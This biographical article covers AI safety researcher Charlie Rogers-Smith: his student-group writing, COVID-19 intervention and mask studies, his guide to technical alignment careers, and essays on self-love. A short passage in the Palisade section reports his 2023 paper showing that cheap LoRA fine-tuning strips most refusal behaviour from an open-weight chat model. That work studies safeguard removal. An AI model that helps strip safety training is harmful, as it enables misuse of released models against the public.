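# Charlie Rogers-Smith: AI safety career guide, community writing and research with Palisade Research

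## Who is Charlie Rogers-Smith and how did he come to AI safety?

Charlie Rogers-Smith is a researcher and writer in AI safety, the field that studies how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. He is known there for *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, a 2022 guide for people considering entering the field, and for two 2023 papers on how cheaply someone can remove the safeguards from a publicly released AI model. He wrote the papers with Jeffrey Ladish, Simon Lermen and Pranav Gade. He previously worked on the statistics of COVID-19, and before that he wrote advice for people running student groups.

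AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Writing a career guide to it is field-building, which means bringing people, skills and money into a research field rather than doing the research. Much of Rogers-Smith's writing comes out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Many of its members regard advanced AI as one of the most important problems to work on.

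The 2023 papers involve open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter because their weights, the trained numbers that determine how a model responds, are public. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, typically by having people or another AI system judge its answers and rewarding the safer ones. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small amount of new data. Developers use it to adapt a model to a task, but anyone with the weights can also use it to train the model to stop refusing.

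Rogers-Smith's papers and posts date much of his career, but they do not mention his degree, his university, any grants to him or any work as an adviser.

### Student groups

The earliest item that can be dated is *A model of an EA group*, an article on how to run a local effective altruism group. It appeared first on the website of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement, and then on the movement's online forum. It was out by 4 August 2018, when Cullen O'Keefe, president of a student group at Harvard University, quoted from it in *Harvard EA's 2018–19 Vision* (O'Keefe, 2018) and credited it to the Centre. The evidence that Rogers-Smith wrote it comes from Rogers-Smith himself, who introduces a quotation from it in *All of Charlie Rogers-Smith's Comments + Replies* with the words "In A Model of an EA Group, I claim".

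EA Funds' slightly different version of the article, *A model of an EA group*, contains the only clue to his own part in such groups, a remark that "the writer mostly has experience with student groups". He does not name the group or university, or give his position. The article does show that he was aware of risk from AI by then, because the books he suggests giving to a committed member include *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI.

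There is also no record of how Rogers-Smith first encountered effective altruism. In an undated comment, he says only that his relationship to the movement changed "quite substantially" when he went from being "very online" to being in a community.

### COVID-19 research

By 2021 he was doing statistical research on the pandemic. *Mass mask-wearing notably reduces COVID-19 transmission* (Leech, Rogers-Smith and colleagues, preprint, June 2021) lists him as an external collaborator to OATML, the Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning Group. An external collaborator works with a group without belonging to it, so this is not evidence that he studied or held a job at Oxford.

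He is the third of 24 authors on the larger of two published studies. *Understanding the effectiveness of government interventions against the resurgence of COVID-19 in Europe* (Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues, 2021) estimates how much each of 17 measures, such as closing schools or banning gatherings, slowed the virus in Europe's second wave. Epidemiologists' estimates from the first wave compared closed schools with open schools in early 2020, which had no distancing, testing or extra ventilation. Closing a school that already takes such precautions should prevent fewer infections.

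No existing dataset recorded the measures in enough local detail, so the team built one by hand from press releases, ordinances, legislation and news reports. A second researcher then re-entered every item, with access to the first researcher's sources but not their entries. Collecting the data took 950 hours and produced more than 5,500 entries for 114 regions of Austria, the Czech Republic, England, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Switzerland, covering August 2020 to early January 2021.

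To connect these dates with daily cases and deaths, the authors used the reproduction number *R*, the average number of people whom one infected person goes on to infect. An epidemic grows when *R* is above 1 and shrinks when it is below. In simplified notation, their model sets *R* in a given region on day *t* to

*R*(*t*) = *R*₀ × exp(−β₁*x*₁ − β₂*x*₂ − … − β₁₇*x*₁₇) × exp(*z*(*t*))

*R*₀ is the region's starting value with no measures in force. Each *x* is 1 on days when a measure applies and 0 otherwise, and each β is the strength of that measure. The last term, *z*, is a random walk that can drift up or down from week to week to account for changes in transmission that the recorded measures do not explain. The model calculates daily infections from *R*, shifts them by the delay between catching the virus and appearing in the statistics, and compares the result with the reported cases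 and deaths. The method is Bayesian. It starts with a prior belief about each β, here that most measures have small effects, and updates that belief on the data. Each estimate is therefore a range of plausible values.

Closing nightclubs cut *R* by 12%, and closing restaurants, pubs and cafes, or shops and close-contact services such as hairdressers, each cut it by the same amount. Closing leisure venues cut it by 3%. These effects multiply rather than add, so together they cut *R* by about 34%, close to the 35% that Sharma and colleagues report for all business closures (95% credible interval 29% to 41%).

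If every measure in the study had been in force at once, *R* would have fallen by 66% (61% to 69%), compared with 77% to 82% in studies of the first wave. The strictest package that each region actually adopted cut *R* by 56% on average (40% to 64%). The sharpest contrast with the first wave was in closing schools and universities, which earlier studies had ranked among the most effective measures but which cut *R* by only 7% (4% to 10%) in the second wave. The study attributes this mainly to precautions inside schools, which is plausible but can't be proved from its data.

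They also tested both sets of estimates on the third wave, using national data from six countries between January and May 2021. First-wave estimates overstated the observed changes in *R* by 18 percentage points on average, while second-wave estimates overstated them by 2. This is the paper's best evidence that the lower second-wave estimates were not just an artifact of the model.

The study is still observational. If people grew more cautious in the same week that a rule came in, the effect of their caution could be wrongly attributed to the rule. The researchers reran the analysis under 86 alternative conditions and found that some measures were consistently more effective than others, but they acknowledge that they don't know how strong the hidden influences were. They also assumed that a measure works equally well in every region, and they could not reliably separate the effect of closing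 schools from that of closing universities.

The second study, *Mask wearing in community settings reduces SARS-CoV-2 transmission* (Leech, Rogers-Smith and colleagues, 2022), took longer to publish. It was still under review at *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, in October 2021, according to the University of Bristol blog post *Neglected aspects of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021). The journal published it on 31 May 2022, with Rogers-Smith as the second of 14 authors. Most earlier work had looked at mask mandates and produced conflicting results, whereas this study measured mask wearing directly.

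Their main source was a survey of Facebook users with nearly 20 million responses, and they added about 559,000 responses from the United States. The data covered 92 regions (55 countries and 37 US states) from May to September 2020. The statistical model is from the same family as the one for Europe but adds the factor exp(−α*w*), where *w* is the share of people who reported wearing a mask in public most or all of the time. It also adjusts for other government measures and for how much people moved about, based on smartphone location data. They centred the prior for α on zero, so the model started with no bias towards masks helping or harming.

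Going from no mask wearing to everyone reporting that they wore one corresponded to a 25% fall in transmission, with an uncertainty range of 6% to 43%. At the levels of wearing people actually reported, the reduction in the average region was 19%. When Leech and colleagues modelled mandate dates instead of wearing, they found no effect. Mandates had raised wearing by only 8.6% on average, and most people who took up masks had done so before the law required it. They conclude that mandate dates are a poor guide to what masks do, not that mandates are useless.

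The range of 6% to 43% excludes zero but leaves the size of the benefit very uncertain. People overstate how often they wear masks, and in one Kenyan study the gap between reported and observed wearing was 77%. If that happened here too, universal wearing would do more than the estimate suggests. People who put on masks may also have kept their distance in ways that the movement data missed. One check replaced the wearing figures with a straight line between each region's first and last values, to test whether the general upward trend alone could produce the result. It gave an effect of 7.6%, with a range from a 20% increase in transmission to a 30% decrease. Since that range includes a 25% decrease, the check is only mildly reassuring. The findings also come from a single summer, when most masks were cloth or had no quality rating.

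This work put Rogers-Smith among people who worked on AI, though it was not AI research and he has not described it as his way into the subject. Three of his co-authors on both papers, Sören Mindermann, Yarin Gal and Jan Brauner, later helped write a 2023 paper on detecting lies told by language models. The forum writer thanks Mrinank Sharma, the first author of the European study, in a 2021 essay on self-love, which helps confirm that he and the epidemiologist are the same person.

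### The abandoned doctorate

That essay, *You are probably underestimating how good self-love can be*, contains his only known account of changing career plans. He had been aiming for a PhD in machine learning, "partly because I thought it would make me worthwhile". Once he felt worthwhile without it, he stopped pursuing it and found that he could think more freely about which strategy best served his values. He describes the episode under the heading "Risks", to warn readers that their goals and strategies may change even if their values stay the same. He also got less done for a while as his sense of external obligation fell away.

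He doesn't indicate whether he had applied anywhere or held an offer, so he is best described as having dropped a plan to do a doctorate, not as having left one. He made the decision sometime between mid-2020 and November 2021, which overlaps with the COVID-19 research. The essay refers to events of May 2021, and another forum post was linking to it by 29 November of that year. When he wrote it, he had been practising what he describes for less than a year.

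Rogers-Smith also mentions in passing in the essay that he had an aversion to studying AI safety, because it confronted him with how little he knew, which he took as proof that he was worthless. So he was already thinking about AI safety, and for a time avoiding it, before he wrote for others who wanted to enter the field. He does not say that he gave up the PhD to work on alignment. He writes that he became freer to choose a strategy, but does not name the one he chose.

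### The career guide and Palisade Research

His next documented step, within about a year, was *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, a guide from mid-2022 with details of who was hiring as of May. He wrote most of it at Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford that hosted effective altruism events, and he thanks Elizabeth Garrett for the stay. The alignment researcher Neel Nanda helped him start the project. He drew freely on written advice from established researchers, including Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave and Buck Shlegeris, and says he "straight-up copied" some of it. He also thanks twelve people for feedback. By 2022 he had access to a good number of people in a small field, though it is unclear from the acknowledgements who, if anyone, was paying him.

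The next record of his career is from October 2023, when the first of his AI papers to list an employer or host appeared. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) gives his affiliation as Palisade Research. The paper showed that fine-tuning on a budget of under $200 could remove most refusals from an open-weight model made by Meta. Palisade is a nonprofit that investigates the offensive hacking abilities of AI and whether people can keep control of the most advanced models. Its executive director is his co-author Jeffrey Ladish, who had earlier helped to build the information security programme at the AI company Anthropic. The affiliation does not show Rogers-Smith's job title or whether he worked full-time, and there is no public date for when he joined.

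He seems to have since left Palisade Research. Its team page in February 2026 listed 18 people, from the executive director to the operations managers, but not him. Team pages can omit contractors and occasional collaborators, so he may still work with the organisation informally, and the page does not show when he left. No later position appears in his papers or forum posts, and his present role is not publicly documented.

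## What does his guide to alignment careers advise, and how well has it held up?

Rogers-Smith published *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* in June 2022 for people who already accept the case for working on alignment but have not started. He first warns that technical work may be the wrong choice for them. Governance, security, forecasting and grant-making also reduce the risk from AI, and he thinks great work in one of these probably does more good than mediocre technical work, because a few people account for most of the impact.

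Rogers-Smith copied his description of the different roles almost entirely from a careers FAQ by Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google's AI lab DeepMind. He also quotes Adam Gleave and others on where to work and how to get hired. Readers learn the standards of people who hire, though it is sometimes hard to tell whose opinion they are reading.

Feedback on the draft was mostly positive, but Rogers-Smith writes that he would not be surprised if some people judged the guide "net-negative", because it could push readers towards or away from theory, engineering or a PhD. In late June 2022, *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research* (tlevin, 2022) urged people early in their careers to try technical safety research for a few months and referred them to the guide for more detail. By May 2023 tlevin had withdrawn that conclusion and thought most of them should work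 on AI governance. This doesn't show that the guide did harm, but it is an example of how such advice can go wrong, because anyone who had followed it could by then have spent a year retraining.

### Roles and tests of fit

The guide distinguishes theoretical work from empirical work, which involves experiments on existing AI systems. It also distinguishes research leads, who add value mainly by choosing and directing projects, from research contributors, who add value mainly by carrying out projects quickly and well. Leads rely heavily on research taste, the ability to judge which problems and experiments are worth pursuing.

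| Role | Work | Skills | PhD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research lead (theoretical) | Proposes and leads projects that need mostly thinking and writing | Extremely strong reasoning and research taste, strong knowledge of alignment | Helpful |
| Research contributor (theoretical) | Rare; in May 2022 he knew of openings only at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit | No list; he points to the Center's hiring post | Not stated |
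| Research lead (empirical) | Proposes and leads experiments | Strong research taste, strong knowledge of alignment and machine learning, moderate programming | Not strictly necessary, but most leads have one |
| Research contributor (empirical) | Carries out projects that others propose | Strong programming, moderate research taste and knowledge of alignment, usually strong machine learning engineering | Not necessary |
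| Professor | Leads research, teaches and supervises students | Strong research taste and knowledge of AI, moderate communication | Necessary |
| Software engineer | Builds tools that speed up research | Strong software engineering, ideally from the start | Not stated |

Rogers-Smith has no strong view on which type of work is most valuable, so he tells readers to choose by personal fit. He says people who want to lead empirical research should be able to get into a top-20 PhD programme in machine learning. Very roughly, that takes a first-author paper at a workshop (a smaller event, usually attached to a conference) and about a third-author paper at a major conference such as NeurIPS or ICML. For people who would contribute to research without leading it, he quotes DeepMind as saying it was probably interested in interviewing anyone who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical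 machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. Andy Jones of Anthropic had a similar test, which was whether a candidate could, with a few weeks' work, add a feature to a major machine learning library or fix a serious bug in one. Rogers-Smith notes that Jones was describing people Anthropic would hire immediately, not people who could reach that level with practice.

The engineering tests are closer to the job than the PhD test is, because reproducing a paper uses the skills that a contributor needs every day. Getting two early publications depends partly on finding a good supervisor in time and, as Rogers-Smith concedes, on luck.

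He has much less to offer on theory. "I don't know that much about theoretical work, sorry," he writes, and he repeats this in each of the four passages on testing one's fit for theory and pursuing it. His main test is whether the reader could have got into a top PhD programme in mathematics or theoretical computer science if they had aimed for one as an undergraduate. He also suggests that they spend about 50 hours reading on one topic and another 50 trying to say something new about it, mainly to find out whether they enjoy the work. He considers theory the riskier path because it builds fewer transferable skills and less credibility outside the alignment community.

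### Whether to do a PhD

Rogers-Smith, who had dropped his own plan for a doctorate, treats a PhD as the default route to leading research but not the only one. He thinks mentorship from a great researcher and a good environment to practise in matter most. People find these most often in a PhD and sometimes in industry.

He thinks people disagree about PhDs mainly because they disagree about how well PhDs train research taste. A secondary reason is that they disagree about how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, will arrive. A PhD looks like a poor choice if AGI is 5 years away, because the student probably won't do anything useful before then, but the delay matters less if it is 15 years away.

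An invented student, Ana, shows how his questions work. She has just finished the third year of a four-year computer science degree. She programs well, has reproduced one machine learning paper and is first author of a workshop paper, but has no conference paper or job offer.

Ana mainly wants to do research rather than engineering. If she didn't, the guide would rule out a PhD. She is halfway to the publication standard and could probably reach it during her degree, shortly after it, or after 6 to 12 months of full-time research. Rogers-Smith estimates that engineers make upwards of $100,000, which PhD students rarely get even with extra funding, but Ana doesn't mind earning less. She also thinks she would thrive with plenty of freedom, weak incentives and possibly little feedback. Rogers-Smith adds that depression, anxiety or ADHD makes a PhD harder without ruling it out, and that anyone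 affected should take special care to find a supportive supervisor.

His other questions are about specific offers: whether Ana's PhD work could help with alignment, whether she could change topic if she lost confidence in it, and whether a job in industry would give her better mentorship. She can't answer these yet, so the guide's advice is to spend the summer on research, with a supervisor who has time for her and publishes regularly at top conferences. The summer matters because papers that come out after she applies won't count. She should then apply for both PhDs and research engineering jobs and compare the offers. Research experience helps with both kinds of application, whereas engineering experience helps less with a PhD application.

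AGI timelines could still change the decision. According to *AI safety technical research*, a career review by the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, a PhD takes four to six years, so Ana would finish five to seven years from now. If AGI is 15 years away, she would then have eight to ten years to work as a trained researcher. If it is 5 years away, she would have none, and an engineering job on an alignment team would look better even if the mentorship were somewhat weaker.

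### Forming views, building skills and finding money

Rogers-Smith wants people who direct their own work to form their own views on alignment, which means being able to reason from basic beliefs about the world to a conclusion, such as that a research direction could reduce the risk, without having to defer to anyone. He thinks some directions are worth orders of magnitude more than others, even within a single subfield. Newcomers can't simply follow the experts, because most researchers think that most alignment research other than their own is useless or even harmful. His suggestions include paraphrasing a researcher's view back to them until the paraphrase is right, and setting a timer for an hour to write about a question such as how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Contributors have less need for their own views. DeepMind was happy to talk to candidates with very basic knowledge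 of alignment, though those candidates would have to trust DeepMind to choose valuable projects.

He advises people to spend their first few years after university wherever they will grow the most, even if that is outside alignment. He reasons that most of a person's impact comes later in their career, and that most good mentors work in other fields. But he warns against becoming excellent by advancing AI capabilities, and calls scaling up large language models "probably pretty bad".

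He also thinks people apply for funding too rarely. An application to the Long-Term Future Fund, his default choice, took one or two hours, and he argues that a rejection probably won't hurt an honest applicant later. Students could ask for money for tutoring, a laptop, therapy or time to study, even if they were not yet doing useful alignment research. The case is persuasive because applying has so little downside, but he gives no acceptance rates.

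### The dispute over AI companies

The main criticism in the comments under the guide concerns jobs at AI companies. Rogers-Smith worries that people will build skills for a couple of years and then never switch to the most valuable alignment work, because they can easily convince themselves that their current work is helping. He says this can happen even at labs that claim to focus on safety. In the next sentence, he calls working at Anthropic, DeepMind, Redwood Research (a safety nonprofit) or OpenAI "a safe bet".

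One commenter shared the worry but was very surprised by the list. Redwood seemed fine to the commenter, but the other three were the leading developers of AI capabilities, and telling newcomers to trust them seemed "very bad". The commenter asked whether Rogers-Smith meant the whole companies or only their safety teams, and wanted the text to make this clear because the guide had become the usual one to give people seeking careers advice.

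There is no record of a reply. He probably meant the safety teams, since he goes on to discuss people who can't get into one of those places and might instead build skills "outside of safety teams". That reading doesn't fully answer the objection, because his own reasoning implies that none of these jobs is a safe choice. Elsewhere in the guide, he warns that people can get stuck on research that only sounds helpful "even if you join a safety team".

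80,000 Hours is more cautious. It says Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are probably the top three companies for learning empirical research, but warns that working at a leading AI company carries some risk of doing harm.

### Reuse and revision

In its older *AI safety researcher career review*, 80,000 Hours had already made Rogers-Smith's guide its top recommendation for people who knew the field well. The July 2023 replacement, *AI safety technical research career review*, has much the same role types and tests of fit. In the current version, 80,000 Hours thanks Rogers-Smith for his help and says it based the review "in large part" on his guide.

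BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, published its own version of the guide, credited to Rogers-Smith "with minor updates by Adam Jones". The new introduction replaces the essays Rogers-Smith had recommended to beginners with BlueDot's alignment course. An audio recording of Rogers-Smith's guide also became one of the course's readings.

Most other comments were grateful, including one from an undergraduate who wished the guide had existed a year earlier. One reader thought it should also cover social scientists and people who manage human data collection, since alignment research needs both. People were still linking to the guide in forum posts in June 2026.

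### The advice in 2026

Some details are out of date. The application deadlines passed in 2022, and theoretical contributors now have more places to look for work. 80,000 Hours lists roles at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and universities as well as the Alignment Research Center.

80,000 Hours still uses DeepMind's test of reproducing a paper, but AI has changed what a successful reproduction shows about a candidate. In *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can reproduce papers from several disciplines, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra earned an average partial score of 59% in about six hours per paper. It passed the 90% threshold for a full reproduction on only 13 of 93 papers. In *RECLAIM* (2026), Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues gave four cheaper models 100 machine learning papers from NeurIPS 2025 to reproduce. The best model reproduced 41% of the papers with released code, data and trained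 weights, while the best result for papers without code was 15%.

AI can therefore do much of the work for a candidate, but not all of it. Rogers-Smith tells readers to look for "hard-to-fake" signals of competence, and ranks an open-source replication with a blog post among the better ones. That signal is now much easier to fake. Reproducing a paper is still good practice, especially in checking results. The most common error in the 400 *RECLAIM* runs was writing the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers, which the agent did in 63 runs.

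AI has also started to do some of the work that the guide assigns to leads. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed each experiment and interpreted the result, while a separate AI coder, the same one in every run, wrote and ran the code. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the baseline. They then calculated

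compute multiplier = expert's computing time ÷ model's computing time, at the same score

If an expert needs 20 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Each of its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

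Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems themselves, so they did not test whether models can choose problems, which is the most important part of a lead's job. They also gave the models a clear score to improve, which alignment researchers often lack. When they withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the comparison is harsh on the model because the experts could see their scores. Models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a newly invented component, but neither did any of the experts' submissions.

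People still seem to be better than AI models at judging which safety projects are worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose between pairs of AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The estimate for human researchers was 77%. Each model's score could be off by about 10 percentage points, and the experts' choice may not be the project that would succeed.

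*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) found a similar weakness in research on language processing. Six models proposed 415 experiments, and AI auditors judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new. But there was no clear evidence that a model's top-ranked experiment was better to run than the first one it wrote down.

This evidence strengthens Rogers-Smith's case for forming one's own views, because choosing the problem is the part of research that AI has not yet been shown to do well. It also weakens his reassurance that contributors can do useful work without such views, since their main strength in 2022 was fast, accurate coding, and AI now does much of that work.

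Theoretical research is changing too. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) told groups of AI agents to make progress in several areas of optimisation theory and physical science, without giving them any scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced so many notes, drafts and proofs that the two researchers estimate a full review would take them months. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, and they see it as an open question how people should now learn a field. The experiment did not cover alignment. Mathematical alignment research is probably more exposed to automation than conceptual work, because a computer can check a proof, while conceptual arguments, as Rogers-Smith notes, are rarely watertight.

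80,000 Hours argues that timelines should not much affect whether someone does a PhD, because personal fit matters more than delay, forecasts are very uncertain, and students can do useful work during a PhD and drop out if AGI looks close. This is a good argument against ruling out every PhD, but it is harder to accept when forecast timelines are short. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into an existing forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. Still, a student who starts a PhD in autumn 2027 would finish between 2031 and 2033, after both dates.

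Rogers-Smith was therefore right to make the decision depend partly on timelines. He does not apply the same reasoning to his advice to focus on becoming excellent early in a career, though that advice also depends on having time to use the skills later. If AGI is only a few years away, the case for following it is weaker, as is the case for a PhD.

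## What has he argued about effective altruism groups and motivation?

Outside his career guide, Rogers-Smith has written about which members a local effective altruism group should spend its time on, and what should motivate people who want to do a lot of good. He argued about group priorities in a 2018 forum exchange with Richenda, who managed LEAN, a project that supported local groups. Most of his writing on motivation dates from late 2021.

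### Whether groups should run their own projects

The exchange took place under Richenda's article *Why Groups Should Consider Direct Work*, which was online by mid-June 2018. Direct work here means projects with a tangible result, such as volunteering, fundraising, advocacy or research. The usual advice was for groups to leave direct work to professionals and focus on community building, which means finding people, teaching them the movement's ideas and helping them plan their careers.

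Richenda thought groups were losing good members because of this advice. In LEAN's 2017 interviews, several organisers reported that newcomers liked the ideas but found nothing to do, and some members who answered a survey asked for more practical projects. She also thought the advice wrongly assumed that people who weren't working on a project would give that time to community building, when many would give it to another cause or to none.

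Rogers-Smith replied that it matters which people a group keeps. He quoted his own article on running a group, *A model of an EA group*, which describes the group as a funnel that people enter when they first hear about effective altruism. Some drop out at each stage, and the rest come out at the bottom in high-impact careers. The time it takes to convince a stranger that the ideas are reasonable could instead go into a detailed career plan for a committed member. According to the article, most of a group's value is likely to come from its most motivated and knowledgeable members, so getting a few of them all the way through is worth more than moving everyone forward one stage. He added that even the best people may stagnate if organisers are busy with something else.

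He also objected that Richenda had compared direct work with weak alternatives. He agreed that it was probably better than weekly philosophical discussions, but he didn't think groups should be holding those either. He thought it should be compared with the best community building that groups knew how to do, such as career planning sessions. He liked projects that build members' skills for later work, but worried that they might steer students towards whatever is easiest to practise. He wrote that fundraising is easy to try as an undergraduate, whereas experience in AI safety is harder to get "and maybe not even desirable", though four years later he wrote a guide to getting it.

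Richenda answered that she wanted projects alongside career planning, not in place of it. She said some talented people never get through the funnel, or leave afterwards, because the group gives them nothing substantial to work on. She also doubted that organisers' time was always the limit, since a small group can repeat a careers workshop only so often before it runs out of people who want to come. The thread contains no further reply from Rogers-Smith.

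An invented case shows where they disagree. Suppose a group's organisers have ten hours a week and five members who are seriously considering a career change. If supporting those five properly takes all ten hours, any time spent on a fundraiser is time taken from them, and Rogers-Smith is right. If it takes six, the organisers can spend the other four on a project that keeps two restless members, and lose very little.

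LEAN's experience suggests that many groups had spare time. Organisers asked LEAN for activity ideas more often than for anything else, and a significant number of groups mostly held discussion meetings. The evidence that projects would have kept people from leaving is weaker. Richenda concedes that it would be hard to survey those who had left, so her survey covers people who stayed. She also doesn't compare groups that ran projects with groups that didn't.

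Other commenters were similarly divided. One would rather see a group like Oxford's help a single member become an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a large funder, than raise $100,000 for effective charities. That was twice what all the groups in LEAN's survey had reported raising. The same commenter thought it would be disingenuous to offer members ineffective projects just to keep them. Another replied that students learn to do useful work by trying it and failing.

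The funnel article is less absolute than Rogers-Smith's comment. It accepts that a new group may need to put newcomers first. It also acknowledges that focusing on the people with the highest potential works against an inclusive and diverse community, which it calls "a large limitation".

Richenda also noted that organisers with a proven record had told LEAN that they, too, needed regular and tangible experiences to stay motivated. Rogers-Smith did not take up this point, and he wrote little about it in his article beyond remarking that motivation grows at social events as members become "more accountable to each other". By 2021 he had become much warier of obligation as a motive.

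### Self-worth as a motive

Rogers-Smith posted *You are probably underestimating how good self-love can be* on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, in November 2021. The post builds on tweets by the AI researcher Nick Cammarata. He uses "self-love" to mean affection for oneself that doesn't have to be earned, like the affection people feel for a newborn child.

Rogers-Smith argues against a common way of motivating oneself, in which people tie their self-worth to what they achieve and count on the pain of failure to make them do better. He thinks this often works badly because the world is unfair and hard to control, so people get hurt however hard they try. Fighting oneself also uses up energy. And people whose self-worth depends on the facts become afraid to look at them, like a child who wants to be a writer and can't admit to a spelling mistake. His own example was his aversion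 to studying AI safety. This fear is especially harmful for researchers, who need to notice their own errors.

Rogers-Smith had worried that people who feel worthwhile whatever they do will stop trying, or "turn into jello". His main answer, from Nate Soares's essays *Replacing Guilt*, is that the goals belonged to the person all along, so someone who wants to save the world will still want to when their self-worth no longer depends on it. He adds that shutting down the part of oneself that cares would not be self-loving. He also cites *Don't Shoot the Dog*, a book on training, for the claim that animals and people learn best from rewards without punishments, and guesses that this also applies to how people treat themselves.

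Soares's argument applies to goals that a person really holds, but not to goals pursued mainly to feel worthwhile. Rogers-Smith gave up a PhD that he had pursued partly for that reason. Besides such changes of plan, the risks he lists include a temporary drop in output, which he experienced himself. People can also mistake what they are aiming for. He used to direct what he thought was compassion at unpleasant emotions to make them go away, and later decided that compassion meant letting himself feel them fully. He advises readers to work out what their current motivation does for them before they change it, because even guilt may be useful.

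### What the critics asked

Howie Lempel, one of the first commenters, found the essay more approachable than other writing on the subject, which seemed to him to claim that self-love suits almost everyone and has almost no downsides. Rogers-Smith rejected both claims. He guessed that self-love takes some tolerance for risk, which people who are already doing well might rightly lack. He also thought a few people might do most of the good, which could justify taking a risk on a large improvement. He applies the same idea in his advice on groups and careers.

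Lempel asked whether his values had stayed the same. Rogers-Smith replied that saving the world used to be at the centre of his universe and that his own wants were now, although he very often wanted to try to save the world. He called this more a change of framework than of values, but he also said that he cared about himself much more than before. That is a change in values by most people's standards, and it weakens the essay's reassurance. He also said that he would follow his wants if they changed.

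Lempel also asked Rogers-Smith whether his earlier self would have approved of the change. Rogers-Smith thought that even at his most productive he would have chosen it if he had known that his existing path carried a decent chance of burnout. If he had known that he would never burn out, he was "genuinely uncertain". His case for self-love as a way of doing more good therefore depends heavily on how likely burnout is. In an invented example, a person under pressure does 100 units of work in a normal year and 20 in a year of burnout, but would do 90 every year without the pressure. Pressure then increases their total work only if they are burnt out for fewer than one year in eight.

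He said he was producing more value in total than in 2017, his best earlier period, mostly because he had become more competent. He was not yet getting things done as well as he had then, but he gave himself an 85% chance of surpassing that level within the next two years. About two years later a reader asked for an update, but the thread contains no answer.

The most critical comment came in about 2023 from Ben Pace, one of the people who run LessWrong. He argued that self-worth should respond to the state of the world, because a person's worth is a fact, not something they can choose for convenience. He thought a would-be writer who lacks a necessary skill may have to give up being a writer, and should grieve the loss. He also thought adults should hold themselves to higher standards than newborns, and he did not love adults unconditionally. He judged the attitude by whether it moves people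 to do difficult things, and he suspected that it instead leaves them satisfied as they are.

They disagree partly about words. Pace uses "self-worth" to mean what a person amounts to, while Rogers-Smith uses it to mean whether a person deserves care. Rogers-Smith could accept all of Pace's facts about the failed writer, since he wants people to see their faults clearly and says that self-love makes this easier. Pace thought the extra energy was a good sign and agreed that people can do things just because they want to. They still disagree about whether self-love makes people work less hard, and neither had data on that.

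Rogers-Smith admits that his only good argument about how often people lose their drive comes from looking at those who have tried. He and others report caring more, and Cammarata says he has never seen anyone turn into jello. If these reports are accurate, they show that more self-love need not mean less caring. They don't show how common that outcome is, which readers need to know to decide whether to try it. People who lost interest in their goals have little reason to post about it. People also tend to start such practices at a low point, when some improvement is likely anyway, and Rogers-Smith expected that his good results had a lot to do with how badly he was doing beforehand. One reader reported "phenomenal" results after ten days of meditation but added that it was too early to know whether they would last.

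### Norms, beliefs and burnout

Soon after publishing the essay, Rogers-Smith joined a discussion about whether effective altruism pushes people too hard. The discussion was about an essay by the writer Sasha Chapin, titled "Your Intelligent, Conscientious In-group Has Bad Social Norms Too" according to *Reaction and reply to Sasha Chapin on bad in group norms*. Chapin had seen friends in effective altruism, and in the rationalist community around LessWrong, fall into despair when they organised their lives too rigidly around the group's principles. He blamed toxic norms, meaning rules that make people feel that large parts of themselves are bad. The forum post *Sasha Chapin on bad social norms in EA* points out that he didn't intend this only as criticism of those two communities.

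Rogers-Smith recognised much of what Chapin described but doubted the explanation. He wasn't sure these were norms, because he thought most people who had been around for a while would strongly disagree that you should never stop thinking about your impact. But he thought enough young people were affected to make the subject worth discussing. In his own case, status had not been a big part of the problem. The greater danger was "taking my beliefs really seriously". He had allowed himself to care only about saving the world, and had optimised for it ruthlessly and "very naively", even when this harmed his wellbeing.

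He also thought that this kind of optimising fails by its own standards. Careful thought about impact is central to effective altruism, but someone who pursues impact too intensely and naively won't save the world. Likewise, people who reject every belief they can't yet justify will form less accurate beliefs, because a vague feeling of confusion is often the first sign of a mistake. One reply, apparently from another commenter, objected that Chapin's text was about adopting beliefs with no justification, which is very different from trusting one's gut in this way.

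Chapin's explanation and Rogers-Smith's can both be right. Experienced members may reject a rule that newcomers still pick up from what they read, especially if they know the movement mainly through the internet. This fits Rogers-Smith's own experience, since his relationship to the movement changed once he was in a community and no longer mostly online. If so, groups could help by having experienced members tell newcomers that they do stop thinking about their impact. The one-to-one meetings he recommended in 2018 would be a good place to do this. Rogers-Smith himself proposed self-love, which he thought could solve many of these problems "on an individual level".

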